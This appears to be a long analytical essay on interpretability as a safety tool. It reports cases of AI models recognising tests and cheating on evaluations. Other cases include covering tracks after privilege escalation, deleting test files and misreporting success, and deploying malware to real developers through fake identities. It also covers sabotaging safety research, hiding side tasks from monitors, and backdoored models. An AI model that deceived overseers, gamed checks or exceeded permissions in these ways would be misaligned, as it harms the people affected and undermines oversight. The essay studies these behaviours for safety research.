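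| The model behaves well only because it recognises tests | Its recognition of a test holds back bad behaviour | It recognises tests but would behave the same way anyway | It behaves worse when researchers suppress the recognition, but not after unrelated changes of the same size |
| The model deliberately hides what it does | It represents hiding as a purpose of the action | Its activations reflect a text or task about secrecy | It discloses more when researchers suppress the representation |

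### Do networks learn to search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the first of these fears. Training searches for weights that score well, and the network it produces might itself search for plans that best serve some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Developers choose the objective used in training but not the one inside the network, so a mesa-optimizer could be very good at pursuing something they never intended.

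They argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour. This makes it a natural question for interpretability, and chess is a convenient place to start because people know what looking ahead in chess involves. A network might evaluate a sequence of future moves, or it might only recognise promising patterns on the current board, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

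Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They removed the engine's hand-written search program and examined only its network, which picks a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not, because simple patterns were less likely to be enough to solve these.

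In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The network has a separate list of activations for each square. If it chooses the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, its activations for h4 should affect that choice even though no piece has moved there yet.

To test this, the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. They chose alterations that greatly changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one. Patching the square of the third move, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the square of the first move were bound to matter. Of the remaining squares, even the most influential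 had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head also often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network computes about 1.5 million attention values for each position. Setting only the value for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe could read off the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The patching shows that the network also uses this information.

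This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but not quite of search, because Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies widely between positions. Finding the mechanism is also not enough to predict what the network will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes cases in which learned preferences override the same network's look-ahead.

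### Reading and changing a plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of planning, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The agent in the study plays Sokoban, a puzzle that requires pushing four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. Nobody gave the agent a planning algorithm or an explicit model of the game.

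The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately, which is consistent with a search that improves with more time.

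They then edited the agent's plans in levels built with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never step here" to the activations for squares on the short path, and added an arrow pointing down the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, compared with about 30% for random directions of similar size. Similar edits made it push a box along a longer route in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random directions.

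So the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it is mostly examples where a route changed for what looks like a good reason.

Language models plan too, at least over short distances. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between a model's average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and at the end of lines with another. They then used that difference to steer the model at a single token before it wrote the second line of a couplet.

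Steering the model towards a different rhyme also changed earlier words in the line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The model was choosing earlier words to suit the planned rhyme. Similarly, when a model answered a question, its planned answer affected whether it wrote "a" or "an" beforehand. Maar and colleagues found planning in every model family they studied, including models with only a billion parameters.

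### Why planning is not misalignment

If even small, ordinary models plan, finding a plan in a larger one is almost no evidence that it is dangerous. The chess network looks ahead to find good moves, and the Sokoban agent's plans end at the targets. These results show that training can produce planning, which some sceptics doubted. But Hubinger and colleagues separate the question of when learned algorithms become optimizers from the question of what objectives they pursue, and the experiments mainly address the first.

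To show that a planner is misaligned, researchers would need to find out how it ranks its plans. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a tool that could read the agent's planned route might show whether it ended at the coin or at the far wall. Researchers would still have to build a level with the coin in an unusual place, but unlike watching the agent play, the tool would let them see where it was heading before it acted. That would matter if the action were harmful.

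A chatbot's aims would be much harder to read. The Sokoban researchers could guess that the agent would represent directions for each square, because the game is played on a grid. Nobody can guess as easily what a language model would represent while pursuing an unintended aim over weeks of work. The plans in Maar and colleagues' experiments cover only a single line of verse or one short answer.

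### How often do models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a more immediate worry because much of the evidence that today's models are safe comes from tests. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. If they can also suspect this without mentioning it, developers who search only the written text will underestimate how often it happens.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but NLA descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness of being tested 16% of the time. The NLA indicated awareness on 26% of problems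 in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on the company's website.

The last figure is important because an NLA's descriptions can be false. If the NLA mentioned tests at random, it should have done so about as often in ordinary conversations. It may still mention them more often just because a situation is dramatic or artificial, and the comparison can't rule this out because ordinary conversations contain few opportunities for blackmail. A model could also recognise a test without intending to behave differently. SWE-bench, for example, is public and its problems have a recognisable format.

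Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison for Claude Mythos Preview. In automated audit conversations, they found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases, the model had not mentioned a test. As a control, they examined about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company and found signs of awareness in seven. Anthropic cautions that false signs might be more common in real work with higher stakes. A separate probe, built from prompts that did or did not mention a test, agreed only weakly with the NLA.

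Such awareness can look harmless. In one audit conversation, a simulated bank customer made remarks that hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model gently offered crisis resources, which was right whether or not the customer was real. The model's written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in distress, but the NLA's output described an assistant being assessed "against a rubric".

Newer models show more awareness of being evaluated. According to Cheema, an AI judge found internal signs of this awareness linked to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

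The 96% includes conversations in which the model considered that it might be in a test and then ignored the possibility, whereas the 43% counts only those in which the judge thought this awareness had shaped what the model did. That is the judge's interpretation of the readings, and nobody has shown that the model would have acted differently without the awareness. Researchers also cannot learn much by comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, because it suspected one in almost every run.

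### What happens when researchers suppress the recognition?

Researchers can use steering to get around this. They find a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested, subtract it while the model takes a test, and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to about 8%. If the steering worked as intended, the original score of 0% had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

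Steering might cause misbehaviour by itself, for example by disrupting what the model learned in safety training. So Anthropic's researchers steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview along three directions related to tests and monitoring, and compared the results with steering along control directions. They derived the controls from pairs of sentences unrelated to tests or monitoring, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving.

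Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. The controls mostly had smaller effects or no clear effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole change. The drop in mentions of testing also suggests that the steering affected its intended target.

But the controls don't rule out that the direction represents more than awareness of being tested. Prompts about tests also tend to involve traps, suspicious requests and people with bad intentions, so subtracting the direction they share might also make a model less wary of users. The results give some reason to suspect this, because the largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. A more trusting model would probably cooperate more with them even if its belief about being tested had never affected its behaviour.

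Researchers could check by applying the same steering to real conversations, in which the model rarely suspects a test. If its willingness to help with misuse rose by the same amount there, the steering would be working in some other way. They could also make the tests more realistic without changing the activations. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. Both approaches have limits, because suppression may leave the model with some ability to recognise tests, and Anthropic thinks its models may recognise them more consistently than researchers can detect.

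The results for Mythos Preview are also evidence against the worst version of the fear, in which a model's good behaviour is entirely an act. Its tendency towards deception, power-seeking or self-preservation changed little when the recognition was suppressed. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic has published no comparable estimate for Claude Mythos 5.2.

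### Backdoors and probes

The third fear is that a model will hide what it is doing. Researchers got early evidence about this from the internals of models they had deliberately made deceptive. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers studied models with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

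The researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's activations after "yes" and after "no" in answer to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from safe ones almost perfectly, although the researchers had built it without using the trigger or any examples of that behaviour.

This showed that a probe for a general idea such as danger could find a specific hidden rule, but not that ordinary training produces such rules or that a probe would find an accidental one as easily. The researchers suspected that inserting a backdoor might make it unusually prominent in the activations.

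### When Claude Mythos Preview covered its tracks

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally hid what they had done, although nobody had planted this behaviour. Anthropic has not seen it in the final version.

In one case, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and called its approach "sneaky". The code would also disable itself after running. According to the model's comment in the code, this was to keep later comparisons of the file clean, which could have been an honest reason.

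The internal readings pointed to a different one. Features for strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the cleanup commands, and the NLA described them as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when the model wrote the line that set off the exploit.

These readings justify a closer look, but they could have a harmless explanation. Self-deleting code that raises its own privileges looks like malware, and a feature formed from descriptions of malware could respond to such code regardless of why the model wrote it. The NLA might likewise have attributed a motive based on the kind of code, as a human reader would. The readings would be more convincing if suppressing the concealment feature made the model leave the code in place or tell the user about it. Anthropic does not describe such a test for this case.

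Another example shows how easily a feature's label can mislead. In one training task, a fault had left the model without its tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labeled as guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered it.

The internal readings were most useful in the case of the leaked answer, where the model chose a range that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Its written reasoning showed that it chose this range to avoid suspicion, but could not show whether it had looked for the answer on purpose. No worrying features were active when it wrote a database search that was too broad. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active only once the answer appeared. This suggests an accident followed by a cover-up rather than a plan to cheat.

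Anthropic also interprets some later readings as a sign that the model did not quite believe its own excuse, because features for rationalising theft were active when it wrote that its actions were unintentional. This interpretation is less convincing, since the earlier readings supported the claim that the leak was an accident. The features may have been responding to the model's deliberate decision to use the answer.

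In two further cases from training, the NLA's output suggested that the model was thinking about a grader it never mentioned. One task prohibited macros, which are small built-in programs, but the model used them and added an unused variable stating that it had used none. The NLA described this as a "trick to obscure intent". The other task prohibited changes to test files, but the model deleted one that its own fix had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

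In the second case, the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for graders. They are inclined to trust the NLA because the references were so frequent, and they suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. But the instructions for that task mentioned a reward, which could also explain the references to a grader. The researchers did not test whether internal representations of a grader affected the model's behavior in either case.

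### Do models scheme when nobody has trained them to?

Scheming is deception that serves an aim the developers would oppose, so hiding a mistake is not enough to qualify. In the Mythos Preview cases, the model hid improper methods of completing its assigned task. Evidence of scheming would have to show the model pursuing the same aim across unrelated tasks, and the system card reports no such evidence.

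Behavioural studies give a similar picture. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems unrelated to the task. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, which AISI takes as a sign that the behaviour depends more on training than on ability. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

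Internal evidence could test that judgment. A model that denies cheating may be lying, or it may not represent what it did as cheating. If a reliable probe for rule-breaking stayed active during the denial, lying would be more likely. The probe would also have to stay inactive when honest models answered the same question, because the question's mention of cheating could activate it on its own.

An incident at the institute in July 2026 is harder to explain innocently. The institute was running cybersecurity exercises with internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 mistook two outside software developers for legitimate targets. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how the model created false identities and offered one project a bug fix that contained hidden malware. A second fake account, posing as an independent reviewer, vouched for the code. When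 another user pointed out that the code was malicious, the model denied wrongdoing, replaced the malware with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accident. The developer refused the change, and the institute found that no harm had resulted.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the institute as calling what the model did "goal-directed deception" of a kind that had been largely theoretical until recently. The model had considered whether its surroundings were real and at one point wrote that the consequences were genuine, but it carried on with the attack.

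The incident confirms an important part of the threat model, that a capable model may deceive real people because doing so helps it reach a goal. But the goal was to complete an assigned hacking exercise, so the incident does not show that the model had a hidden aim of its own. The evidence came from the model's actions and written reasoning, not its internals, roughly as Segerie had predicted.

The institute also tests for sabotage directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model working as a research assistant at an AI company could undermine safety research. It also examines whether models can tell these scenarios from real use. In later results, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and that its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning.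 Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. The institute says it cannot rule out that models behave better in its tests because they recognise them.

Tests that find no scheming are therefore reassuring only to the extent that they are hard for the model to evade. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that developers should measure a model's ability to evade them, including how well it can recognise a test, act covertly and control what its written reasoning reveals. If a model is poor at all of these, tests that find no scheming are decent evidence that there is none.

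Anthropic has measured some of these abilities in Mythos Preview. A schemer might deliberately misbehave too rarely for a test to catch it. To see whether the model could act this rarely on purpose, the researchers asked it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. It never took the action in 4,000 attempts without help making random choices. When they suggested a way to generate randomness, it took the action 18 times, or 0.45% of the time.

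Mythos Preview did better than Claude Opus 4.6 at hiding a harmful side task from a monitor that could read its reasoning. When the researchers instructed it to try, it succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. Its advantage was greatest when it could reason at length. Unlike Opus 4.6, it usually did not mention the side task in its reasoning.

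## How complete must the understanding be, and is the effort worth it?

Reading a few activations can help explain why Claude Mythos Preview hid one mistake, but it cannot show that the model hides nothing else. Evan Hubinger based a scale on this difference in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). The question of what a particular attention head does concerns only one part of a model, but to rule out a hidden goal anywhere in the model, researchers must understand every part that might contain one.

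### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger also asks what the tools have to cope with. Inspecting a finished model is easiest. Explaining how training produced it is harder, and it is harder again to build a tool whose readings stay true after developers train the model on them. By a deceptive model he means one that understands something about its training and plays along in order to manipulate it. His eight levels fit into a grid:

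| | Inspect the finished model | Explain how training produced it | Trust the tool after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some parts of the model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The whole model, if it is not deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | (part of 7) | 7 | 8 |

Developers who had reached only level 4 or 5 could not tell whether a model was deceptive, so they would not know whether their tools were good enough for that model.

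Hubinger still sees level 6 as the point where solving alignment becomes feasible. With tools at that level, developers could train a model not to do something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before it became deceptive. This works only if deception does require it. Hubinger notes that a model with short-term aims might cooperate with later versions of itself, and so behave much like one that plans far ahead.

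Hubinger expects levels 7 and 8 to be harder because a deceptive model can choose its own strategy, while gradient descent only makes small, local changes that researchers might learn to follow. For example, a model could decide to behave well until something very strange happens, and then reconsider everything. It could do this without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts. Hubinger concedes that gradient descent is harder to counter in some ways, since it changes the weights directly and uses far more computation than the model does when it runs.

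In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie judged that researchers had reached only level 2 and already had negative results at level 4. Most successes since then also cover only parts of a model. Goodfire's experiment with rewards from probes comes close to level 3, but its probes read a frozen copy of the model, so it doesn't show that a tool stays reliable when a model is trained directly against it.

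The hopes for interpretability need very different levels:

| Hope | Understanding needed | What partial success still buys |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a known fault | The parts that cause it (level 1) | A better fix, even if the rest of the model stays opaque |
| Catch some hidden faults | Enough parts for accurate alarms (level 1) | Some faults that other tests miss |
| Show that no serious fault remains | The whole model (level 4, or 7 if it may be deceptive) | Slightly more confidence |
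| Build understandable networks | Anything from a few named concepts to the whole network | A chance to correct or predict particular behaviours |
| Reward good reasoning | Readings that survive training (level 3, or 6 for a guarantee) | A push towards honest work, if hiding costs the model enough |
| Predict new abilities | How mechanisms form (level 2) | Warnings about mechanisms that earlier models had |
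| Confirm a feared mechanism | The parts that carry it out (level 1) | Evidence about one model |
| Rule out a feared mechanism | The whole model (level 4 or 7) | Weak evidence that it is absent |

### Would a list of every feature be enough?

Enumerative safety is one plan for guaranteeing that a model is safe. Researchers would list every feature in the model and check that none is dangerous. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

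Even a complete list would face Segerie's objection that harmless parts can combine, with each other or with the outside world, to make a model dangerous. He later gave the example of a model with a backdoor. If researchers train an SAE only on text that never triggers it, they will not find a feature for the hidden behaviour.

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, Dmitry Vaintrob agrees that a complete list is probably too hard to make, but thinks it may also be unnecessary. An engineer can check whether a bridge is stable without examining the crystals in its steel, because the small details affect the large structure only through a few properties that engineers understand. If networks have a similar separation between scales, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and perhaps only a few behaviours of that size are active at each token. Researchers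 could then check each token for signs of deception with little effort.

Vaintrob also answers the worry that a clever model could encrypt its thoughts. He accepts that a network could in principle hide deception that nobody could find. But training produces only networks that gradient descent can learn, and these may be much easier to check than the worst possible network. Similarly, no method can prove how every possible program will behave, but people have proved important properties of many real programs. He calls his account a "plausible myth", meant only to show that the plan isn't hopeless, and gives none of its parts more than even odds.

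### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao wants explanations to pass strict tests. One test replaces a feature's activations with those its written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference.

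A common way to score such a test is

score = (L_random − L_explained) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_random is its loss when researchers scramble the part they want to explain, and L_explained is its loss when they preserve only what the explanation says matters. If these are, for example, 3.0, 5.0 and 3.28, the score is (5.0 − 3.28)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 86%. Segerie cites a case where researchers reached 86% for an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model, after refining their hypothesis four times.

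A score like this can make an explanation look more complete than it is. In the example, the explanation raises the model's loss by about 9%. If loss follows a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a model trained with a sixth of the computation would reach the same loss. The unexplained 14% may therefore include much of what makes a strong model better than a weak one.

Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, using weaker tests in the meantime. But he thinks researchers have little incentive to write more rigorous papers unless their colleagues value rigour more, because the results may look no more impressive than older ones.

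Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, but he thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt. A supporter in the comments argued that less ambitious methods are limited because they mostly find a signal of bad behaviour and select against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. Someone who fully understood the model, the supporter argued, could correct the cause instead. The supporter considers a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work and a great deal of AI labour, even if its present results are very limited.

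A critic replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Researchers might settle for strong but unproven answers to particular questions, but he had become less hopeful about this too. When researchers remove one component, others often compensate, and some attention heads make the right answer less likely. Both effects make it hard to tell what a component contributes. He also wondered why such a limited goal would be called ambitious.

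### Google DeepMind's case for partial understanding

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and chooses a measurable stand-in task on today's models. If the problem is detecting a scheming model, the stand-in might be an auditing game in which researchers try to find a motive planted in a model. The team then tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

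The change came partly from the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a limited number of features. After six months, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. It learned far more from testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, where they did worse than simple probes.

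The team also thinks time may be short. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, which makes work on today's models more useful. It wants ambitious research to continue, and its members differ in how much they value it. But it thinks too many researchers choose basic science because they find it appealing, so it advises them to check after about two weeks whether an open-ended project is making progress.

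A stand-in task can also mislead researchers. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases and still miss subtler deception.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that researchers who take this approach do the extra work of using a model's internals but still have to compete with simpler methods that don't use them. It argues that the work that survives is whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. Its example is NLAs, which can describe thoughts that a model did not have and give no way to trace a claim to part of an activation.

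That is a real danger, but a stand-in task can itself measure understanding. In the hidden-motive game, an auditor has to work out why a model behaves oddly. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict something they have not yet observed, as when Gao's team predicted that its model would fail on long nested lists. Contrary to the objection, unreliable descriptions can also be useful. An NLA pointed researchers towards the faulty training data behind Claude's stray Russian replies.

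### Amodei's race

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He feared this would be too late, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He urged AI companies to put more people on interpretability and governments to require companies to disclose how they test their models. He also supported export controls on chips, since a one- or two-year lead over China would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

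Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In July 2026, it set a related goal that included systematic assessments of Claude's alignment. When it retired that goal on October 19, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of those assessments.

This shows that the company uses the tools, but not that they catch most problems. Agents with an NLA usually failed to find the planted motive without access to the training data, but that test involved one unusual fault and a fairly weak agent, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic's current audits succeed. Nobody has published a detection rate for accidental faults, which is what the target is about.

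METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. If so, it has also become harder for interpretability to keep up. During a five-year interpretability programme, AI would advance as much as it previously would have in ten years. The programme could keep up only if AI also sped up interpretability research.

### The case for spending less

Segerie wrote that perhaps his main problem with interpretability was that it implicitly supports the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous AIs and then align them. He would rather nobody built them. He also objected that the field was attracting too many people. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of one AI safety training programme were about interpretability. He thought many of the people drawn to the field could reduce risk more by supporting regulation, testing models for dangerous abilities, or explaining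 the danger to the public. One of the programme's organisers replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, not to produce safety research.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that interpretability researchers misunderstand what kind of thing a neural network is. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. If a paragraph could explain what a modern model's terabytes of weights do, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, and a system often becomes dangerous in those cases.

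Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor record. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced the values in some of the network's layers with random ones. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to have fewer resources and think safety plans should assume that it will fail.

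Their argument about length is strongest against short explanations. Olah expected a full explanation to be enormous, perhaps as long as an operating system's code. People could consult it a piece at a time, but they would then need some assurance that the unread pieces did not matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. This also involves looking inside a network. Anthropic does something similar when it steers a model along a direction that represents being tested. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism therefore applies to reverse engineering a network from its smallest parts upwards, and much less to the methods that Google DeepMind now favours.

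More than a year after his essay, Segerie, who posts as Charbel-Raphaël, had become more hopeful about the field, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He also saw promise in controlling models through their activations. But he still could not name a mechanistic method that beat more ordinary techniques at a practical task on a realistic model.

Potts is enthusiastic about interpretability, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he had no safety success to report. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. Interpretability has since had some practical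 successes in the diagnoses of 2026, though mostly alongside simpler methods.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Segerie's entire framing of the question. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. On this view, interpretability deserves support because it is the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Ngo later made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind's change of direction, asking people to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing only projects they expected to produce benefits within ten years.

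Segerie answered that this argument could be used to defend any research, so someone still has to compare the prospects and difficulties of each line of work. Another reply to Ngo was that most progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk should usually pursue them. Ngo's argument is a good reason for some researchers to follow their curiosity, but it isn't enough to decide how many should. One commenter also pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had helped to create the danger.

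### Does interpretability make AI advance faster?

Interpretability research may also help people build stronger networks, which Segerie gave as a reason to be wary of publishing it. He cited architectures inspired by induction heads and a method for speeding up models that resembles the logit lens, a tool for reading a model's prediction of the next token from its middle layers. The second example is weak because the paper on that method did not cite the logit lens. He also thought an AI that could rewrite GPT-4 as clear, modular code would itself be dangerous, since it could probably use the same skill to improve AI systems.

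Olah expected interpretability to speed up AI progress somewhat, but he replied in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that the harm and the benefit would occur together. Both depend on whether engineers who understand networks can design better ones than automated search can. If they can't, interpretability would still be useful for audits.

Potts confirms that interpretability has improved models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their own analysis method to find an image classifier that was then the best in its class. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Potts lists these as achievements, but they also support Segerie's concern. They don't fit Olah's reply very well, because an engineer can use one insight to improve performance without making the network any easier to understand.

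Interpretability's effect on AI progress so far seems small compared with other causes. Segerie later wrote that he had probably been wrong about the harm, since interpretability had not significantly increased what AI could do. He still would not be very surprised if it led to a new and much more efficient kind of AI. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research in general, and interpretability research could slow down without changing that.

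### Can AI systems do the work?

Hubinger thought that scale was the only obstacle to understanding the main parts of a model, and that researchers would have to automate much of the work. Researchers already use language models to label features, and an NLA uses one to describe activations. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that NLAs were used in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In ten of them, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognized it was being tested, though in most of the 16 the model hardly ever said so. Reading that many activations by hand would have been impractical.

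Automation could greatly reduce the time needed to label a network's features. If a person took one minute to label each of a billion features, the job would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any given time in September 2026. If they could label features at the same speed, they would finish in just over three weeks. A complete list would then be feasible, but the labels could still be wrong, and the list would not show what the features do in combination.

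AI systems can also search for better methods if they have a score to improve. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes a system that Anthropic presented in August 2026. It reads the literature, proposes a way to train a model out of a fault, tries it, and keeps what works. It improved benchmark results for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on, without reducing the models' general abilities. The magazine cautions that this doesn't show the improvements hold outside the ten benchmarks.

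Interpretability doesn't yet have scores that would be safe for an automated researcher to optimize. An NLA trained from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, and partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on several common measures. An AI told to raise those scores might produce explanations that score well but are wrong. The strict tests that Gao prefers are harder to game, but if every method scores zero, an automated researcher can't use them to see which of two failures is closer to success. Tests of intermediate strictness may therefore be more useful now than when people did all the research.

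People would also have to trust the AI that does the interpreting. If it is a copy of the model under study, it may have the same blind spots, or even a reason to hide them. Developers can test it on models with planted faults, but it may be less reliable on other kinds of faults.

### What would change people's minds?

Gao's critics would have reason to reconsider if researchers could explain randomly chosen parts of a capable model, and the model still performed well when only what the explanations describe was kept. One sceptic in the discussion of Segerie's essay said such results would bring the field much closer to success, even if they took a lot of labour. So far, researchers have mostly chosen the parts that looked easiest to explain. Gao's bet will look much worse if explanations still score zero on strict tests after AI systems have put years' worth of work into raising the scores.

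The case for partial understanding depends on simple tools continuing to work, or at least failing in ways that people notice. It would weaken if a probe that had passed every stand-in task missed deception in a new model without warning, or if the first dangerous systems turned out to be very different from language models. The most relevant result for those who want to spend less on the field would be a contest on models whose faults the auditors don't know beforehand. Auditors with interpretability tools would have to find more faults than auditors who used the same time and computation on behavioural tests.
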